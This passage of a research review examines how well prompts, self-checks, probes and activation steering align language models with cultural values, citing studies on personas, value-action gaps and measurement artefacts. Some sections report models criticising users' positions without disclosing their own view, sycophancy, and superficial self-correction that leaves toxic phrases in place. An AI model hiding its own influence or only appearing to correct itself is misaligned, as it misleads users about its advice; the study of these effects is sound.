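Jeripity Venkata also reports that the models' advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than the values of people in the user's country, but more collectivist than Japanese people's values. These comparisons rely on survey results converted to the 1 to 5 scale, and the conversion looks wrong. After conversion, Indians score 2.39 on divorce and Americans 2.10, with higher scores meaning more individualist. Yet in the survey averages that Rigouts Terryn and Bulté used, Americans rate divorce at 6.6 and Indians at 3.1. This problem doesn't affect the comparisons between prompts, which don't use the converted scores.

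A single rating for individualism mixes position with tone. Suppose two answers both tell a woman to keep her career, and one adds a paragraph about respecting her in-laws. A judge might rate that answer as more collectivist even though the recommendation is the same. The shifts in this study could therefore be partly or wholly in tone.

### Warmer wording, much the same action

Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, measured the wording, practical guidance and recommended action separately. They gave 600 questions from an English-language advice forum to eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The study covered 12 languages besides English. In one condition, the model read and answered the question in, say, Korean, and the researchers translated the answer into English. In the other, it answered the English question in English as a "native Korean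 speaker".

In a separate task, the models chose between three kinds of action. One was redirection, which covers indirect approaches such as seeking mediation or changing the channel of communication.

| Recommended action | Plain English | Answered in the other language | Native-speaker persona in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confrontation | 34.1% | 28.8% | 32.3% |
| Redirection | 52.0% | 57.6% | 53.4% |
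| Disengagement | 13.9% | 13.5% | 14.3% |

The persona barely changed the overall mix of recommended actions, while answering in the other language changed it about three times as much. The persona's advice contained more positive and affiliative words than the translated advice. But an AI rater judged the persona's advice less concrete and less attentive to the other person's feelings, and the advice gave users less help with planning. In one example, the Korean-language answer suggested softening criticism of a boyfriend by saying it was meant to help the relationship. The persona's version told him to stop defending himself and take responsibility.

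This is the clearest evidence that a cultural instruction can add friendly wording while leaving the recommendation close to the default. Individual answers could still have switched in ways that cancel out in the totals. Won and Hu also had no answers from real Korean speakers, so they could not tell which method was better aligned. Most of the questions were about everyday friction at work or at home, where populations may disagree less than they do about divorce or abortion.

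### From survey answers to other tasks

Even a real change in a model's survey answers might not carry over to other tasks. In *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment*, Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez (2025) had GPT-4o respond as someone from the United States, China, Japan or India to 72 opinion questions with two options each. GPT-4o either picked an option, reasoned before picking one, or wrote something open-ended, such as an editorial or a social media post. Another model classified each open-ended piece by the option it supported.

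| Country | Option only | Reasoning first | Open-ended writing | Open-ended pieces with no clear position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 29% |
| China | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 40% |
| Japan | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 31% |
| India | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 32% |

The first three columns show how similar the model's answers were to those of the country's people, with higher numbers meaning a closer match. Reasoning first gave the best score for every country, but the gains were small and the confidence intervals overlapped. The loss of clear positions is more striking. About a third of GPT-4o's open-ended pieces were unusable, compared with fewer than 2% of its answers when it only had to pick an option. The similarity scores leave out the unusable pieces, so they cover only the writing that took a recognisable side.

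Bravansky and colleagues conclude that fixed survey results are a poor target, because the values people want from an AI system depend on what they use it for. Their experiment supports the narrower claim that developers can infer little from a model's survey score about what it will write in an editorial.

### Stated values and chosen actions

The value-action gap is psychologists' term for the difference between what people say they value and what they do. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) tested seven models for this gap, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. They combined 12 countries with 11 topics, such as health and religion, and 56 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list. For each combination, the model stated whether it agreed with the value and separately chose between an action that expressed it and one that went against it. In one Indian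 workplace scenario, a model rejected the value "social power" but chose to make decisions for the team and enforce its own deadlines.

The stated value and the chosen action disagreed in 14% to 19% of the 7,392 combinations, depending on the model. Claude endorsed a value and then chose the action against it in 903 cases, and did the reverse in 203.

The researchers also report that several models were less consistent for African and Asian countries than for Western ones. Claude's F1 score was 0.50 for Germany but 0.31 for the Philippines. F1 depends heavily here on the minority of cases where the model rejects a value, so a country with fewer rejections can get a lower score without having more mismatches. The regional pattern is therefore less certain than the overall rate.

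In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) compared models with people. They turned 3,000 Reddit requests for advice into 15,000 questions, each with four possible actions that expressed different values. Ten models from American and Chinese companies answered the questions, and 47 Americans each answered a sample of about 110. Both the models and the people also completed a standard questionnaire that measures ten broad values, such as security, tradition and benevolence.

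The correlation between the values in the questionnaire and those in the chosen actions averaged 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. Both correlations are weak, and each compares only ten values. Their similarity suggests that much of the mismatch between stated values and actions comes from the measures themselves. For example, someone can value tradition and still think the "traditional" option is bad advice in a particular case.

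Two other results are more relevant to cultural prompts. The models' questionnaire answers were nearly the same in English and Chinese, with correlations of at least 0.95 for every model. Four of the models also took a test in which they either identified the action that best fitted a given value or acted as a person who held that value. They averaged 88.7% when identifying the action and did somewhat worse when playing the person, with the largest drop being 6.6 percentage points, for Gemini on achievement. This is consistent with the finding that forecasts did better than role-play for most models.

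### Reasoning about values before answering

Self-guidance prompts are based on the assumption that a model will give more faithful advice if it first thinks through the relevant values. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) tested a related idea without a target culture. For each of 4,941 dilemmas, GPT-4o stated which of Schwartz's ten broad values its advice should encourage, discourage or treat neutrally. In separate prompts, it then gave advice either directly or after four steps of written reasoning. A judge model identified the values in the advice, and the researchers compared them with those GPT-4o had stated.

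They repeated the test with three other models on about 500 of the dilemmas. The table shows how closely stated and expressed values matched on that smaller set. A perfect match scores 1, and random answers would score about 0.3.

| Model | Direct advice | Advice after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.442 | 0.399 |

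Reasoning made the match worse for three of the four models. GPT-4o's reasoning often mentioned values such as power, achievement and stimulation that its advice then left out, while security and universalism were more likely to remain. Writing down a consideration evidently does not guarantee that it will affect the answer, which is a problem for any prompt that relies on norms the model writes itself.

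The researchers then used software to list the differences between the stated values and those in a draft, plan repairs and have a model rewrite the text. Applying this process to GPT-4o's finished advice raised the match from 0.451 to 0.539 after one round and 0.577 after two. Applying it only to the reasoning had almost no effect (0.432 before, 0.444 after two rounds). In a blind comparison, human raters preferred the repaired advice to the original in 65% to 68% of cases, excluding ties.

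This is one of the more encouraging results for self-calibration, since the procedure compares an answer with a target and revises it. It may have helped that the model had an explicit list of discrepancies to fix and that the software rejected rewrites that lowered the score, neither of which a simple "check your answer" prompt provides. But the target was the model's own stated values, and the final scores came from the same kind of judge that had guided the rewriting. The judge's scores also depended on endorsements of values in the text, and one added sentence about family security could supply an endorsement without changing the advice.

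### Whether a fixed position is a fault

If a model gives the same advice in Sweden and Bangladesh, it may be treating people equally or ignoring how they live. Pourdavood calls these interpretations the universalist and pluralist views and does not choose between them.

A universalist would say that a woman in Bangladesh whose husband wants her to give up her job has as much right as a Swedish woman to hear that she may refuse. Cultural alignment could make such advice worse. In one country, the average rating for parents beating children is 6.01 out of 10, and a model has no duty to match that rating just because the survey recorded it. Consistency across countries also keeps a model from assuming that users want less freedom because of where they live.

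A pluralist can accept much of this and still object that the model's fixed positions go well beyond basic rights. On whether incomes should be more equal, Claude's answer was 2 on a ten-point scale, while national averages ranged from 4.37 to 9.37. That is a political preference, and human rights do not obviously justify giving everyone the same answer. The people who write a model's principles also come from particular places. When Anthropic tried drafting a constitution with public input, all of the roughly 1,000 participants were American.

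Pluralists also worry about the consequences of advice. A young man who comes out to his relatives may face legal or physical danger in one country and mild embarrassment in another. A model could take this into account without changing its position, for example by telling the father in Egypt to support his son and also discussing whom it is safe to tell. Pourdavood's coding would show no change on homosexuality, although the advice would be much better suited to Egypt. An unchanged position therefore doesn't show that the advice ignored the user's circumstances.

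When the disagreement is about the position itself, a model that puts its own judgement ahead of the user's is paternalistic, and one that agrees with whatever the user already thinks is sycophantic. Pradhan and colleagues do not say which is better, but argue that a model should at least disclose when its own position is shaping its advice. This is currently uncommon. In the hypothetical cases, models one-sidedly criticised the user's position in 46% of replies when it conflicted with the side the model had chosen, and in 16% when it matched. In 85% of all the critical replies, the model did not mention having a view. Claude Sonnet 5 disclosed its view in 42% of its critical replies and Grok 4.6 in 1%. Disclosure would make the influence visible, but the researchers cite evidence that warning users about a sycophantic model does not reliably reduce its effect on them.

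Matching a country's values is also difficult because people within a country disagree. Among the Americans whom Huang and colleagues tested, the correlation between two people's values in the advice questions could be strongly positive or strongly negative. About a quarter of Iraqi respondents consider divorce never justifiable, but most do not, and someone who asks a chatbot about leaving a marriage is probably not a typical respondent. Moving the advice toward the national average could mean siding with the relatives the user is trying to resist. The father's message shows the same difficulty, because his parents and his wife already disagree, and if the family is Egyptian, both views are held by Egyptians.

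Universalists can use this to argue for keeping the position fixed, but some users will disagree with a fixed liberal position too, such as a devout Swede who wants help saving an unhappy marriage. What users say about their own values is better evidence of what they want than their country is. But relying on it brings back the risk of sycophancy, since a model that adopts the father's leaning will reinforce it, whatever it is.

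## What changes inside the model

All the evidence so far comes from what models write. With an open-weight model, researchers can also examine the calculations that produce an answer. Doing so may show whether a prompt changes how the model handles a contested question or only makes the wording friendlier, as it did in the advice whose recommendation stayed the same.

### Hidden states, probes and steering

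A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers, often thousands long. The list passes through a series of layers (32 in Llama 3.1 8B), and each layer updates it. The list at a given layer is called a hidden state. Each layer has two main parts, attention and a feed-forward network. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, so the hidden state at the end of a question about divorce can reflect the word "Iraq" two sentences before. The feed-forward network then processes each token separately, and many researchers think it stores the model's knowledge. The model uses the hidden state in the last layer to calculate the probability of each possible next token.

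Nobody can read a concept directly from these numbers, so researchers use a probe, a simple classifier that takes hidden states as its input. To build one for toxicity, they run toxic and harmless comments through the model, record the hidden states and find the weights that best separate the two groups. The weights define a direction, and the probe measures how closely a new hidden state points that way. A common measure is cosine similarity:

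cos(h, w) = (h · w) / (‖h‖ ‖w‖)

Here h is the hidden state and w is the list of weights. The result is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

A probe can show that information is present in a model without showing that the model uses it. To test that, researchers have to change the hidden state and see whether the output changes too. Activation steering does this by adding a direction v with strength α:

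h′ = h + αv

The steering direction is often the average difference between the model's hidden states for contrasting texts, such as the same dilemma followed by a religious choice in one text and a secular choice in the other. Steering adds this direction to the hidden states directly, while a prompt changes them through the text the model reads. Neither method changes the model's weights, so the effect disappears once the prompt or the added direction is removed.

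### The superficial hypothesis

The best-known internal evidence on self-correction comes from Liu, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality*. They repeatedly gave Mistral 7B general instructions, for example to avoid bias and stereotypes in its answers. The study used three tasks:

- **BBQ:** ambiguous questions about social groups, where the correct answer is that there is not enough information
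- **Winogender:** sentences about people in various occupations, where the model chooses "he", "she" or "they"
- **RealToxicity:** prompts that tend to produce toxic text, which the model has to avoid

The instructions improved results on all three tasks. Scores on the two multiple-choice tasks peaked in the first round, while toxicity kept falling over several rounds.

The researchers measured toxicity inside the model with a probe trained on a separate collection of online comments, where it was 91% accurate. For bias, they used the hidden states of ten biased sentences as reference directions. The instructions made no clear difference in the early layers but lowered the toxicity reading slightly from layer 23 onward. On a scale from 0 to 2, the best reading was about 0.98 and the worst about 1.03. On the multiple-choice tasks, the bias reading fell in the attention parts of the later layers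 but rose above its original level in the feed-forward parts from the second round.

The model's text showed a similar pattern. In 87% of 300 RealToxicity cases, the model revised its answer in much the same way each round, tending to add harmless text and leave the toxic phrase in place. In one news item, a footballer had called her opponents "a bunch of cowards", and the model kept the quotation but added that she had since apologised. The researchers therefore proposed that moral self-correction is superficial, meaning that the model takes a shortcut to a better answer without removing the immoral content from its hidden states.

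The small change in the probe's reading is weaker evidence than it seems. The model calculates its output from its hidden states, so a better answer must come from some change in them. The probe shows only that most of that change was in directions it didn't measure. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two directions are usually nearly perpendicular, and a small shift toward one of them can still matter. The shift here seems to have mattered, because the researchers could use the small differences in the bias readings to predict, with 88% to 98% accuracy, whether a second instruction would correct an answer that the first had left wrong.

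They also put the correct answer in the instruction, which raised accuracy to 100% but left the bias reading well above its minimum. That fits the superficial hypothesis, but a simpler explanation also fits. A model has to represent a question about a stereotype to answer it, so its hidden states may resemble those for a biased sentence even when its answer rejects the stereotype.

### Why repeated correction levels off

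In a follow-up, *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) investigated why further rounds of self-correction eventually stop helping. Performance improved and then levelled off across six tasks, including answering questions about images and defending against harmful requests. Removing toxicity took about six rounds on average.

The researchers' explanation is that the instruction activates a moral "concept" in the model, which makes its output less uncertain. They express the idea as

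p(y | x) = Σ p(y | c, x) p(c | x)

where x is the prompt with the conversation so far, y is the answer, and c is either the moral or the immoral concept. Suppose a fair answer has a probability of 0.9 under the moral concept and 0.3 under the immoral one. If the instruction raises the probability of the moral concept from 0.6 to 0.9, the probability of the fair answer rises from 0.66 to 0.84. Once the concept stops shifting, the answers settle too.

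Researchers tested the link between the toxicity reading and uncertainty in Zephyr-7B, a tuned version of Mistral 7B. They took two rounds from each conversation and used the change in the toxicity reading to predict whether uncertainty had fallen. The predictions were right 83% of the time. The two change together, but this test can't establish that one causes the other.

In a more revealing experiment, the researchers inserted immoral instructions in rounds 2, 5 and 8. The toxicity reading jumped at once. The hidden states evidently followed the latest instruction, and the moral instructions in earlier rounds gave no lasting protection. The researchers regard their results as support for the superficial hypothesis.

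"Superficial" can mean that a change is small or that it does not last. No prompt makes a lasting change to a model, because prompts don't change its weights, but a temporary change can still be a real change of position. If a self-check lowers the model's rating of divorce from 8 to 4, the user gets a different answer, even if the next user gets an 8.

The results also provide little evidence about culture. Neither rating divorce an 8 nor rating it a 4 is toxic, so a toxicity probe could give the same reading for both. Testing cultural self-calibration requires a probe for the relevant values, which studies of culture have come closer to providing.

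### Ethics and unfamiliar customs

One possible obstacle to cultural alignment is that a model judges customs by a general standard of right and wrong. Ramezani and Xu (2025), in *The discordance between embedded ethics and cultural inference in large language models*, tested this on six open-weight models, each before and after tuning. They trained an ethics probe on short descriptions of actions that people in the United States, Canada and Britain had labelled good or bad. The best probe classified 82% of new examples correctly.

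The models then judged 1,818 stories from the etiquette benchmark that Ki and colleagues used for their review loop. For each custom that was acceptable in its own culture, the researchers compared the ethics reading with the model's tendency to reject it. The table shows the correlations. A negative number means the model was more likely to reject customs when its hidden states pointed away from its "ethical" direction.

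| Model | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −0.30 | −0.29 |
| Llama 2 13B | −0.30 | −0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.40 | −0.64 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.50 | −0.70 |
| Gemma 2 2B | −0.10 | 0.02 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.05 | −0.27 |

The link was stronger after tuning in four of the six models, which adds to the evidence that tuning affects models differently. Acceptable customs from North America, Europe and Central Asia fitted the ethical direction best, while those from South Asia, Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa fitted it worst, as did those from low-income countries.

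These correlations may partly reflect the same judgement measured twice, because the probe separates approved actions from disapproved ones, and in the etiquette task the model approves or disapproves of behaviour. A steering experiment does not resolve this doubt. Adding the ethical direction to the hidden states of Llama 2 13B made the model reject fewer acceptable customs but also accept more unacceptable ones, as a general push toward "yes" would have done.

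A multiple-choice test avoids most of this problem. One question was whether Poles smile a lot when they meet. The correct answer was that they nod politely but avoid prolonged eye contact, and the wrong answer was that they smile warmly. When tuned Llama 2 13B chose a wrong answer, that answer usually fitted the model's ethical direction better than the correct one did, a medium effect (Cohen's d of 0.51). The effect was smaller for the other five tuned models, between 0.03 and 0.26.

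If a model's ethics do bias its view of other cultures, a self-check could make the problem worse. Asking "Is this answer appropriate?" might lead the model to apply the same Western standard that produced the error, while asking "Is this what most Iraqis think?" at least gives it a different standard. However, Ramezani and Xu mostly studied customs with little moral weight and did not establish whether the effect is stronger for morally charged ones.

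### Moving one value moves others

*Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) turns the Inglehart-Welzel map's ten questions into 600 dilemmas about family, work and the law. In one, a company considers replacing religious holidays with elective ones, and the model has to support or oppose the change. The paper compares the probabilities of the two options instead of having the model write an answer. It calls this probing, but the method measures the model's output and does not use a classifier trained on hidden states.

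Steering directions were built from half of the dilemmas and tested on the other half. The models were small, with 3 to 4 billion parameters, and the target countries were Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam. The table shows the distance from India's position on the map. The "survey profile" is a prompt that describes a typical Indian's answers to the ten map questions.

| Model | Default | Country named | Survey profile | Survey profile and steering |
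|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.45 | 2.58 | 2.20 | 1.86 |
| Qwen3 4B | 3.59 | 3.48 | 2.40 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.66 | 3.59 | 2.55 | 0.75 |

Naming India made little difference, unlike in many of the earlier survey tests. The survey profile helped more, and steering brought Qwen and Gemma close to the target. But for each country, the researchers had chosen the steering strength that brought the model closest to that country's survey position. The result therefore shows that steering could move the models toward India's position, but it doesn't show that the models had accurate information about that position.

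The profiles also seem to contain an error. They describe a typical Dane as "not very happy" and a typical Mexican as "not at all happy", although people in both countries usually report high levels of happiness. Someone may have read the happiness scale backwards, which would have weakened the prompts.

The most important finding for self-calibration is that the two axes of the map moved together, which the researchers call entanglement. They measured it as

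E = |change on the other axis| / |change on the intended axis|

A perfectly targeted change would score 0. Steering alone scored 0.72 for Llama, 0.77 for Gemma and 0.81 for Qwen, so pushing Qwen one unit toward secular values also pushed it about 0.8 units toward self-expression. Adding the survey profile lowered the scores to between 0.53 and 0.74.

Human values on the two axes are also correlated across countries, at 0.47, so some link between them in a model is realistic. But if the axes have a similar spread, that correlation implies a shift of only about half a unit on one axis for each unit on the other. The models' values may therefore be more tightly linked than those of real countries, which would make it hard for a model to match a society that is secular but puts security ahead of self-expression.

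Dang and colleagues report entanglement for prompts as well as steering. A self-check aimed at divorce might therefore also change a model's answers on homosexuality or obedience, for better or worse, and a test that measured only divorce would miss those changes.

### Knowing a norm and following a false one

The closest internal evidence on supplied norms comes from *The Culture Within* by Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), who wrote 9,261 scenarios based on a guide to social customs in 75 countries. In one, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a present. The documented norm is that people open gifts later, and in the false version, people open them immediately. Three models gave advice under several conditions, and two judge models assessed whether it matched the documented norm.

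| Information in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No country or norm | 43.7% | 40.4% | 51.9% |
| Country | 58.2% | 63.2% | 74.5% |
| Country and true norm | 92.6% | 93.1% | 95.5% |
| Country and false norm | 17.6% | 16.2% | 42.9% |

Naming a country clearly changed the hidden states as well as the advice. The researchers measured how far the hidden state at the start of the answer moved when the prompt named each country. It moved least for the United States, which suggests that the models already defaulted to an American setting. The more the hidden state moved, the more the advice tended to improve (correlations of 0.49 to 0.65 across the three models). Countries with similar World Values Survey answers also tended to have similar hidden states (correlations of 0.28 to 0.52). These results are some of the best evidence that naming a country does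 more than add local details to the advice.

A false norm could override what the models knew, even though the correct answer was still available to them. To find out how, the researchers blocked attention to the norm, so that the model could not use it while writing its answer. They looked at scenarios that the model had answered correctly when given only the country's name. With the false norm in the prompt, Llama still gave the right advice in 25.5% of these cases. Blocking attention to the norm raised this to 88.9%. Gemma's figure rose from 17.6% to 85.7%.

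Blocking the norm helped much less where the model had been wrong to begin with. Llama's figure rose from 7.3% to 13.9% and Gemma's from 7.0% to 25.8%. The method can therefore distinguish knowledge a model has but fails to use, which a self-check might bring back, from knowledge it lacks.

Before the model wrote anything, a probe could often predict whether the model would resist the false norm. Given one case where the model resisted and one where it didn't, the probe ranked the resisting case higher 79% of the time for Llama, 84% for Gemma and 92% for Qwen. The outcome depended mostly on how the model processed the norm and only slightly on the country.

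The wording around the norm also mattered a lot. When the prompt attributed the false norm to a guide to local customs, only 5% to 7.5% of the advice was right. When the user expressed doubt about the norm, the share rose to 43% for Llama, 60% for Gemma and 91% for Qwen. A warning that supplied norms may be wrong, like the one in *NORMCRAFT*, could have a similar effect. But this comparison used only false norms, so it does not show how often doubt would make a model reject a true one.

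Fine-tuning the models on correct advice for each country improved their answers when no norm was present, but made them even more likely to follow a false norm. Adding examples that corrected false norms raised the share of right answers under a false norm to between 85% and 93%, including for countries outside the training data. But when the norm was true, the models did 5 to 7 points worse than before any training.

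These findings expose a risk in self-guidance, because a model that writes down a mistaken norm about Iraq may follow it even when it would otherwise have answered correctly. Arif and colleagues did not test norms that a model had written itself, and most of their scenarios concerned everyday customs, so the risk on contested questions is unknown.

### Values that prompts can and cannot shift

Some values may be easier to change than others. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 242 World Values Survey items to 106 models in 625 contexts and converted the answers into scores on Schwartz's ten broad values. The study measures only outputs, so its claims about a model's inner values are inferred from behaviour.

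For two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B, the researchers looked for the simplest method that would shift each value by a meaningful amount, trying a prompt, then step-by-step reasoning, then fine-tuning. If none was enough, they classified the value as fixed in the original training. A prompt was enough for most of the 20 combinations of model and value, including achievement, benevolence and conformity in both models. Prompts did not shift tradition enough in either model, and in Qwen fine-tuning didn't either.

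The categories in between are less reliable. In a second test with different data, prompts shifted four of the five values that supposedly needed fine-tuning. This seems to be partly because the sorting rule could label a value as needing fine-tuning when fine-tuning moved it much further than a prompt did, even if the prompt also worked. For example, a prompt shifted Qwen's score for stimulation by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Power was among the values most sensitive to context in one part of the study and among the most resistant in another.

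Tradition was the only value that resisted prompts in both models and both tests, but only by a small margin. Prompts moved it by 0.19 to 0.20, and a shift of 0.215 in another value counted as a success in the second test. The conversion of survey answers into values is also questionable, because the five AI models that did it linked the importance of friends to stimulation and conformity.

If the result for tradition holds up, it matters for contested questions, because tradition covers religious and cultural customs. Tradition would be one of the main values a check has to change when the target is Iraq and the model's default is closer to the Netherlands. But the result comes from two small models, and the much larger GPT-5.4 did especially well at forecasting other countries' views on religion and science. The study also measured how far a value moved, not whether it moved toward a particular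 population.

When models reasoned step by step, their answers became about 12% less sensitive to context overall, but more sensitive to descriptions of risk. The self-check's written critique is also a form of reasoning, so it might weaken the effect of the country's name instead of reinforcing it as intended.

### Probing a self-calibration prompt

No published study appears to have probed a model's hidden states under a self-calibration prompt for cultural values. Existing work has examined moral self-correction without a target culture, or cultural values without asking the model to check itself. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) found that hidden states just before a model begins to reflect on its work differ clearly from those at similar points where it continues without reflecting. A probe of that kind could confirm that a prompt had triggered reflection, but not that reflection had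 changed the model's position.

A suitable experiment would start by training a probe for position on permissive and restrictive answers to various contested questions. A separate probe for tone would help show whether a critique had changed only the politeness of the reply. Researchers would then apply both probes to the hidden state just before the final answer under four prompts: the default, one that only adds the country's name, one that neutrally asks for a second look, and the full self-check.

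They could also block attention to the critique, as Arif and colleagues did with false norms. In the earlier example, a model lowered its rating of divorce for Iraq from 7 to 4 after a critique. If the rating returned to 7 with the critique blocked, the critique would have caused the change. If it stayed at 4, the country's name or the second attempt would be a better explanation.

Outside researchers can run such experiments only on models whose weights they can download. For closed models such as Claude and GPT, only the developers and people they give access to could run them.

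## Telling a real gain from an artefact of measurement

A self-check can raise an alignment score without bringing the model's answers closer to the views of the people it should match. Any extra text might have changed the answers, or the score might reward bland answers or the right vocabulary. Each of these false gains has a control that can expose it, but most experiments on cultural prompts include only one or two of these controls.

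### Any added text can move an answer

In a drug trial, some patients receive a placebo so that researchers can separate the drug's effect from the effect of being treated at all. Mukherjee, Adilazuarda and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to prompts in *Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?* by adding a detail about an imagined person before each question. Some details pointed to a region, such as a country of residence, a name, a food or a word for a relative. The placebos, which should reveal little or nothing about culture, were an illness, a hobby, a favourite programming language, a favourite planet and a house number.

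The researchers used 30 examples of each kind of detail, in five wordings, with 50 questions from each of four datasets. That made 270,000 answers per model. Two datasets covered regional etiquette and culturally dependent inferences, and the other two covered science and everyday ethics. A model that used the details appropriately would change its etiquette answers for someone from Morocco but not for someone who lived at house number 44.

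Only GPT-4 roughly followed the expected pattern, with answers that varied more with cultural details in the prompt than with placebo details unrelated to culture. The answers of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 varied as much with the placebos as with the cultural details. Llama 3's accuracy also depended on whether a food or a kinship term signalled the country, even though both indicated the same country.

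But an answer that changes with the prompt isn't necessarily wrong. Adding a country's name could change as many answers as adding a house number, even if only the name made them more accurate. In their published abstract, Mukherjee and colleagues limit the warning to models that are unstable under arbitrary cues. They add that a non-trivial share of the supposedly neutral questions were culturally sensitive, so some of the variation there may have been appropriate.

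Evidence from somewhat newer models is mixed. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) compared how placebo and demographic details affected ratings by GPT-4o and Claude. Some placebo details changed the ratings more, but only demographic details changed them systematically.

A house number would be too weak a placebo for a self-check, because the check also adds a second attempt and a written comparison. A neutral request to review the answer controls for the second attempt. A check against the wrong country controls for nearly everything except whether the country is correct. Dao-Sy and colleagues used this kind of control and found that a panel of the wrong nationality gave one model nearly all of DISCA's gain.

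### Answers that depend on the questionnaire

Even with the same prompt, a model's apparent values can depend on how the questionnaire presents the options. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave 180 opinion questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They varied the format without changing what the questions meant, either by reversing the order of the options or by having the model reply with the full text of an option instead of its number.

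The shifts caused by the change in format can be compared with how much 15 countries differ on the same questions. The standard deviation between countries was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about one point on a scale from 1 to 10, and the change in format often shifted the answers by more than that. But this standard deviation is an average over many questions, some of which divide countries very little. On divorce, national averages can be five points apart, so a one-point shift would hide much less of the difference between Iraq and the Netherlands.

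In another experiment, the five models chose between job applicants' cover letters, which GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposing values such as individualism and collectivism. The models' preferences changed significantly on three of six cultural dimensions when they gave reasons before their ratings. A control prompt that requires reasons but no comparison with a target would show how much of a self-check's effect comes from writing out reasons alone.

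Leaving out a neutral option can also make a model appear to hold a position. Mazeika and colleagues had concluded that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than in others. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries with a four-point scale that had no neutral option, and again found a ranking. When they added a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose it every time and the ranking disappeared. GPT-4o may still have a hidden preference and choose the midpoint because it is the safest reply, but the forced choices can't establish that it does.

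In *Break the Checkbox*, Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou also found that reordering the options in World Values Survey questions made models' answers inconsistent, and that models matched human cultures better when they did not have to pick an option. Without options, though, a model may not take a clear side, as happened in about a third of the open-ended pieces GPT-4o wrote in the test by Bravansky and colleagues.

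The wording of the persona matters too. *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness* (2023) tested seven models on seven datasets and reports that demographic details could improve results, but that the outcome depended strongly on how the prompt was formulated and on the model family. According to Khan and colleagues, Röttger and colleagues showed in 2024 that small changes of phrasing could outweigh the differences between preferences. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) identifies nine common types of persona prompt, from "You are a…" to an interview transcript or a surname that hints at a background. Random sampling also adds noise. *To Generate or Discriminate?*, by Pandey, Saha and Choudhury, lists the sampling settings among the factors that make poor results hard to interpret.

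The problem may be smaller for some newer models. Abels and colleagues tried more than a dozen ways of telling models to answer for a country and found only a modest effect on accuracy. But that result applies to the instruction, not to the order or format of the options.

Researchers can control for the effects of wording and option order by testing every condition with several wordings and both orders, then reporting the spread as well as the average. If a self-check improves alignment by 0.3 points and reversing the options changes it by 1 point, the experiment is weak evidence that the self-check works.

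One result in *Randomness, Not Representation* may itself be partly an artefact. Models told to answer for a country were 6.14 times as far from the human data as countries were from one another. An optimised prompt with examples cut the ratio to 1.94. If the national figures are averages, as seems likely, they are mostly moderate, whereas a model has to choose one of four options. An ordinary citizen's answers would also look unusual when compared with those averages.

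### Better averages with less variety

A model can also gain accuracy by giving everyone the same answer. *Aligned but Flattened* documents this in six small models that the researchers fine-tuned on World Values Survey data. Each model then answered 31 questions as individual respondents from 14 countries, who were described by details such as sex, age and education. Alignment rose for every model, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100.

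Meanwhile, their answers became much more alike. The table's diversity score measures how much answers differ between respondents from different countries. The last two columns give the average number of different options a model used per question.

| Model | Diversity before | Diversity after | Options used before | Options used after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.5 | 5.7 | 2.48 | 1.07 |
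| Llama 3 8B | 21.6 | 10.0 | 2.06 | 1.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 | 3.9 | 2.31 | 1.65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 | 5.1 | 2.66 | 1.06 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.3 | 10.0 | 2.39 | 1.42 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.9 | 5.7 | 2.64 | 1.19 |
| Human respondents | 37.9 | | 3.61 | |

The most extreme case was a version of Gemma whose training data left out the United States and Australia. Its alignment rose by 2.2 points even though its diversity score fell to 0.5, which means it gave nearly the same answers for every country.

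The scoring rule helps explain how this can happen. It gives full marks for matching a respondent's answer and partial marks for a near miss. On trust in people of another nationality, 53.8% of respondents chose "trust somewhat", 26.9% "do not trust very much" and 15.4% "do not trust at all", which leaves about 4% for complete trust. A model that always answered "trust somewhat" would score 0.79 out of 1. A model that reproduced the human percentages exactly but assigned the answers to respondents at random would score 0.73. The rule therefore penalises a realistic spread of answers unless the model also predicts which respondents hold which view.

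Nearly all the fine-tuned models answered "do not trust very much" for everyone. That would score 0.74, worse than the majority answer, so the scoring rule can't fully explain the result.

These results come from fine-tuning, and a prompt may not have the same effect. But a self-check that moved every simulated Iraqi to the same moderate answer would also score better under the same rule. Abels and colleagues found that answers from prompted models also varied much less than people's, even when each simulated respondent had a value profile based on a real person's survey answers.

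Their correction starts with the usual remedy, which is to raise the temperature T, a setting that evens out the probabilities of the options. On a rating scale, this also tends to pull the average toward the middle, so they add a second factor that pulls it back:

qₖ ∝ pₖ^(1/T) · exp(β rₖ)

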